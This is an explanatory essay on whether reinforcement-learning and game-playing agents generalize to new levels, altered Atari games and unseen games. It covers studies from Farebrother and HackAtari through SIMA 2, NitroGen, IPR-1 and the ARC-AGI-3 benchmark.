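In the same talk, Pineau turned the joke about the test set into a question, asking the audience whether it was a myth or a fact that reinforcement learning was the only kind of machine learning where testing on the training set was acceptable. The slide's answer was "Not necessarily!" Pineau then described increasingly demanding tests. Researchers could start by using different random seeds for training and testing, then different background videos, and eventually different tasks.

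Some researchers soon thought the problem was largely solved. About two years after the February 2018 essay appeared, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that it was now possible to train agents that generalize to previously unseen domains. This was true of some tasks, especially if the agents had trained on enough variety, but it was too optimistic as a general claim. Even the winner of the 2020 Procgen competition fell far short of a perfect score on new levels.

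More recent descriptions of the field closely resemble those from 2018. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) calls the Atari games by far the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) says that traditional benchmarks typically train and test agents in identical environments, and that researchers rarely check whether agents can handle new situations. Its summary of earlier work on generalization covers sticky actions, CoinRun, Procgen and Minecraft, but not Sonic.

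Both groups were promoting an alternative, so they had a reason to emphasize the problem. Neither repeated Pineau's survey, and the share of papers with held-out tests may well have risen since 2018. But if these descriptions are roughly right, separate test levels became standard only among researchers who study generalization.

A lack of suitable tests can't fully explain this, because Atari researchers could have added a held-out test without changing platforms. Many Atari cartridges came with alternative versions of the game, and the Arcade Learning Environment has supported these since around the time of the Sonic contest. It offers 414 variants of 48 games.

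### Small changes to Atari games

Farebrother and colleagues were among the first to use these variants to look for overfitting. Unlike levels that researchers design themselves, the variants could not have been built to make an algorithm look good or bad, because Atari's programmers had made them decades earlier to entertain people.

The researchers trained DQN on the standard version of each game for 50 million frames, then tested it on other versions without further training. For comparison, they trained new DQN agents on those other versions for the same number of frames. On a version of Space Invaders in which the shields slide from side to side, the agent from the standard game averaged 259 points, while the agent trained on that version averaged 754. On another version, in which the aliens are hidden until hit, the scores were 179 and 518. On a version of Breakout with hidden bricks,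 they were 43 and 68.

Some of the variants are harder than the standard game, so the agent's score could drop on one of them simply because of the extra difficulty. The comparison is useful because the second agent's score shows what the same algorithm could achieve on that variant.

Farebrother's group also found that a network originally trained with regularization and then fine-tuned on the new version learned considerably faster than a new network. As with joint PPO on Sonic, the agent had learned something useful even though it did badly on its first attempt.

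HackAtari allows more specific changes. Gym Retro reads a game's score from the console's memory, and HackAtari writes to that memory while the game runs. In Pong, for instance, the height of the opponent's paddle appears in two places in memory. Researchers can move the paddle by overwriting one of them, but if they overwrite the other, the game restores the old value at the next step.

Delfosse and colleagues used this method to create 50 variations of 16 games. They trained PPO agents on the original games for 10 million frames, then tested the agents and at least three people per game on altered versions. The table gives average scores.

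| Game and change | PPO: original game | PPO: changed game | PPO trained on the changed game | People: original game | People: changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
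| Freeway: all cars the same color | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The most revealing case is Pong, where the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball. The paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and the agent had learned to rely on it. When the opponent stood still, the agent went from winning comfortably to losing badly, although the ball was as visible as before. A saliency map would not have exposed the mistake, because it highlights the ball as well as both paddles, which makes it look as if the agent is following the ball.

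PPO's score of zero in Kangaroo is weaker evidence of overfitting, because an agent trained on the changed game also scored zero. In the original game, the player can earn points by punching monkeys. With the monkeys gone, the agent had to climb to the top of the level to reach the young kangaroo, and PPO apparently never discovered this in either version. It therefore failed at least partly because it didn't explore enough. The same is true of Donkey Kong without barrels, where PPO scored zero whether it trained on the original game or the changed one.

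Blüml and colleagues extended HackAtari to more than 200 variations and focused on changes that shouldn't make a game harder. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the cars don't move. In a version of Space Invaders, the shields sit one or three pixels further right, which people often don't notice. The agents they tested had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, which is the usual standard for Atari research.

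Every algorithm did significantly worse on about 30 variations of 17 games than on the originals. The researchers then compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games, using one variation of each. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. People's scores rose in 13 of the games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the best of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the others dropped even further.

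This comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers chose variations that made most agents do worse and that they expected people to play at least as well as before. The results therefore show how badly agents can fail, but not how often an arbitrary change would make them fail. People also played the changed version last, after nearly half an hour of practice, which may explain some of their improvement.

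An agent can score well even after a large drop. Across the wider set of variations, IMPALA still averaged more than the expert human scores that Atari researchers use as a reference. That average alone doesn't show how much of the agent's skill depended on details of the original games.

Blüml's group also tested agents that receive a list of on-screen objects and their positions instead of the raw picture. Color changes hardly affected them, and the most robust type, which chooses its actions with decision trees, lost only about 20% of its score overall. But most gameplay changes still lowered these agents' scores sharply, so misreading the picture was only part of the problem.

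## Did training on many different games produce agents that can play new ones?

Training on many games has helped agents learn new ones, but the measured gains have mostly been modest. The larger advance came from networks first trained on huge collections of text, images or video. By December 2026, the best of these could learn small turn-based games that were new to them in about as few moves as people need. The evidence is weaker for fast action games like Sonic.

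A new game is a harder test than a new level or an altered Atari game. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the buttons and the objective can change as well as the picture, so an agent that succeeds on held-out levels may still be unable to transfer its skills to another game. Using the same algorithm on many games doesn't show transfer either, since DQN needed a separate network for each Atari game.

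When OpenAI released the full version of Gym Retro in May 2018, it made a similar distinction, describing the Sonic contest as the easier problem and transfer between different games as the harder one. It hoped to scale contestants' methods up to the full collection of games and expected to share its progress over the next year. Its next benchmarks, CoinRun and Procgen, again tested the easier problem.

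### Early attempts

OpenAI had already tried to train general agents with Universe, the platform that preceded Gym Retro. John Schulman, who helped create PPO and Gym Retro, discussed it in a December 2025 interview published by the coding-tool company Cursor. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of his views, Universe was the right idea but perhaps a decade too early. OpenAI had wanted to build many environments and train one agent jointly on all of them, but its models did not generalize. Universe had so many technical problems that its failure is weak evidence against joint training.

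In 2021, DeepMind trained agents from scratch in XLand, a simulated 3D playground where a program generated the terrain and the goals. After practicing millions of different tasks, the agents could make progress on games the researchers had kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. But every game had the same physics, controls and kinds of objects, and the agent received a description of its goal. The new games were therefore more like new Sonic levels with new objectives than like a different console game.

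DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network trained on 604 much less similar tasks, including Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned these by imitating recordings of other agents, and it also trained on text and images. DeepMind mostly tested it on the same tasks, but also fine-tuned it on four held-out ones. The earlier training helped on some of those four but gave no clear benefit on the Atari game Boxing.

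The problem was still open in 2025. In notes for a talk that May, John Carmack, the game programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, argued that researchers should have one agent learn a series of Atari games. A good agent would keep its skill at the earlier games and use it to learn each new one faster.

### Starting with knowledge of the world

A network trained only on Sonic lacks the everyday knowledge that probably helped people on the benchmark. *Pretraining* a network to predict text and describe pictures gives it some of this knowledge, such as what a key is for, before it plays any games.

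Google DeepMind used this approach for SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games. The researchers fine-tuned the company's Gemini model mainly on recordings of people playing, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. The agent sees only the screen and writes out keystrokes and mouse movements. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team reports that the agent understood an instruction to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato" to mean the red house. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its game training used only English instructions. The previous version, SIMA 1, had learned language from scratch and was limited to the words in its game recordings.

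The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 on seven commercial games and three research environments, where it completed about twice as many tasks as SIMA 1 and came close to the human success rate. The team then tested it on two games held out of its game training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. For comparison, they recruited people who had played other video games but not these two. The team reports that the agent could perform nontrivial tasks in unfamiliar games, but does not claim that it could finish one of those games.

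*Game-TARS* (2025) describes another pretrained agent that played unfamiliar browser games. In two of them, Jump-Only and Airplane Flying, it outscored first-time human players. The researchers paused the games while the model chose its next action, an advantage the human players presumably didn't have.

### Learning from 40,000 hours of video

Pretraining can also use games themselves. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate players in 40,000 hours of online video covering more than 1,000 games. Ordinary recordings don't show which buttons the player pressed, so the researchers collected videos in which the player had added a picture of a controller that lights up with each press. They trained a second network to read the buttons from these pictures, and it was correct in 96% of frames.

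They also hid the controller shown in the training videos. Otherwise the agent could have learned to copy the lit-up buttons without looking at the game, much as the Sonic agents had learned to rely on the timer.

The researchers measured transfer on two games. For each, they removed the game from the videos, trained the network on the rest, then fine-tuned it on the missing game. They compared it with an identical network that learned the game from scratch, using the same recordings and computing power.

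| Held-out game | Tasks | Improvement from earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike seen from above | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Combat, with 30 hours of data | 52% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Navigation, with 30 hours of data | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Tasks specific to that game, with 30 hours of data | 5% |

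These are relative improvements, so if the network trained from scratch completed 40% of its tasks, a 25% improvement would raise that to 50%. The gains were larger for the role-playing game, probably because action role-playing games made up more than a third of the training videos. They were also larger for skills that many games share, such as fighting, than for rules found only in the new game.

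The averages of 10% and 25% are not much larger than the 8% that joint training added to Rainbow's score on Sonic. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, and moving to another game is harder than moving to another level. But even an agent trained on a thousand games needed to practice a new one. NitroGen reacts to one picture at a time and cannot plan far ahead, so it would probably struggle with a long detour like the one in Labyrinth Act 2.

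### A thousand games, with 50 held out

The closest test to OpenAI's original plan used many of the same games. For *IPR-1* (2025), Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues collected 1,000 games, 863 of which ran on stable-retro, Gym Retro's successor. They set aside 50 games, trained their agent on different numbers of the remaining games, and tested it zero-shot on the 50. Its scores rose steadily with the number of training games.

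Training on so many games is hard partly because the same button can do different things in different games. Up might make a character climb in one and tilt the camera in another. The researchers therefore trained a network to sort actions by their visible effects, such as how objects on the screen moved, and gave each kind of effect a code. The agent, called the Interactive Physical Reasoner (IPR), chooses a code, and another program translates it into the right buttons for the game.

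To choose its next move, IPR uses two networks:

1. A pretrained vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text, looks at the screen and proposes several sequences of action codes.
2. A world model predicts what each sequence would lead to and how much reward it would bring.
3. The agent carries out the sequence with the best prediction.

During training, the researchers made sequences with better predicted results more probable, so the language model gradually learned to propose better ones.

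It is less clear how much the shared codes helped with new games. In a separate test with ten games held out, the world model's average squared error was 6% lower with the codes than with ordinary button presses, but its error on another measure was 5% higher. The test measured how well the model predicted new games, which is only part of playing them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared IPR with other agents on 200 games chosen to represent the whole collection. PPO and DQN had trained for the objective shown in the table, while GPT-5 had only received instructions for it, so the comparison did not test the agents on unseen games. In the table, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

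| Player | Staying alive | Achieving the game's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the model IPR is based on | 0.105 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5 | 0.140 | 0.371 |
| DQN | 0.121 | 0.445 |
| IPR | 0.252 | 0.493 |
| PPO | 0.125 | 0.534 |

GPT-5 got more than a third of the way from random play to human play without any practice, which an untrained PPO network could not have done. But after training, PPO did better at the games' own goals, and even IPR was far worse than people at staying alive. These results date from November 2025, and newer language models would probably do better.

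### Is it transfer or recall?

A pretrained model may already know the game it is playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. Players have published maps, guides and recordings of that game for two decades, and a model that remembers from a guide where to find an item doesn't need to explore for it. Finishing FireRed is therefore poor evidence that the model could finish a game nobody has written about.

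The model may also get help from its *harness*, the software that connects it to the game. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests. Some harnesses for retro games also supply information from the console's memory, such as the character's exact position. As with JERK, part of the score then comes from the programmers' knowledge of the game.

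One way to limit recall is to test on a recent game. The SIMA Team picked ASKA partly because it first became available in June 2024. By contrast, it picked Minecraft partly because so much has been written about it that Gemini's earlier knowledge might help. A recent game is only a partial safeguard, because the training data of a model released in 2025 may include text about a game from 2024. The team also tested the agent in new scenes created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. These scenes could not have been in the agent's training data.

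Another way to test for memorization is to compare an agent's performance in games with fixed layouts and games that generate a new layout every time. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference between the two for NitroGen. However, they made only 15 attempts at each game, and the games differed in other ways, so NitroGen may still have relied on memory in some of them.

A third way is to vary the game training but keep the same pretrained model. Every version of IPR started from the same language model, which may well have read about some of the 50 held-out games. That could have raised every version's scores, but it cannot explain why training on more games raised them further. The agent may still have practiced something very similar to a held-out game if the training games included a sequel to it or a version for another console.

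### Games invented for the test

The most thorough way to prevent recall is to invent new games and keep them secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, set up a game studio to do this for ARC-AGI-3. Each game has at least six levels, played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

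The designers avoided similarities to existing video games and left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys. They also checked that the games were different from one another. For example, if the shortest programs that solve two games were each 200 lines long, and a single program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, the designers considered the games too similar. People could solve every game, usually within a few minutes.

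The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A perfect score means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Frontier models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

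The scores then rose very quickly. The table combines figures from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the results released on December 4.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
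| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | — |

With the standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that enabling these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both features enabled. Its low official score therefore reflected forgetting as well as difficulty with unfamiliar games.

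Neither harness gives the model any information about a particular game, so the higher scores fairly measure what these models can learn. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

Other harnesses give the model more guidance. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it reached about 99% on the games ARC Prize had published. Opus played first, Fable replayed any game on which Opus had scored below 80, and the researchers kept the better score. GPT-6 Astra later did something similar without Schema. ARC Prize observed that Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. Astra used fewer moves than the median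 human tester on 96% of the levels.

This is much stronger evidence of general skill than a high score on Sonic or Pokémon, because the model could not have memorized the solutions to unpublished games. The model still learns during play, as agents did on the Sonic benchmark, so the test is not strictly zero-shot. But it learns by reasoning about what it has seen, without any change to its weights, and it needs far less practice than the Sonic agents had.

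Training could still have prepared models for this kind of game. *ARC-AGI-3* describes evidence that this had happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, in which numbers stand for colors. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct color for each number, although its instructions didn't explain the code. A company could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games have different rules from the published ones but the same kind of grid and controls. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the published games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. That difference could come from familiarity with the published games, or the unpublished ones could be harder.

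The results also don't show which part of a model's training produced its skill. GPT-6 Astra's skill may come from training on text, from practice on other problems, or from both, so its score is not direct evidence for OpenAI's original idea of training one agent on many games.

ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out much of what makes Sonic difficult. Its games are turn-based and don't require quick reactions. A slow model could still play Sonic through Gym Retro, but it would have to make many more decisions than in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's best run with GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000. Giving a similar model a million decisions on each of the Sonic benchmark's 11 test levels would probably cost far more.
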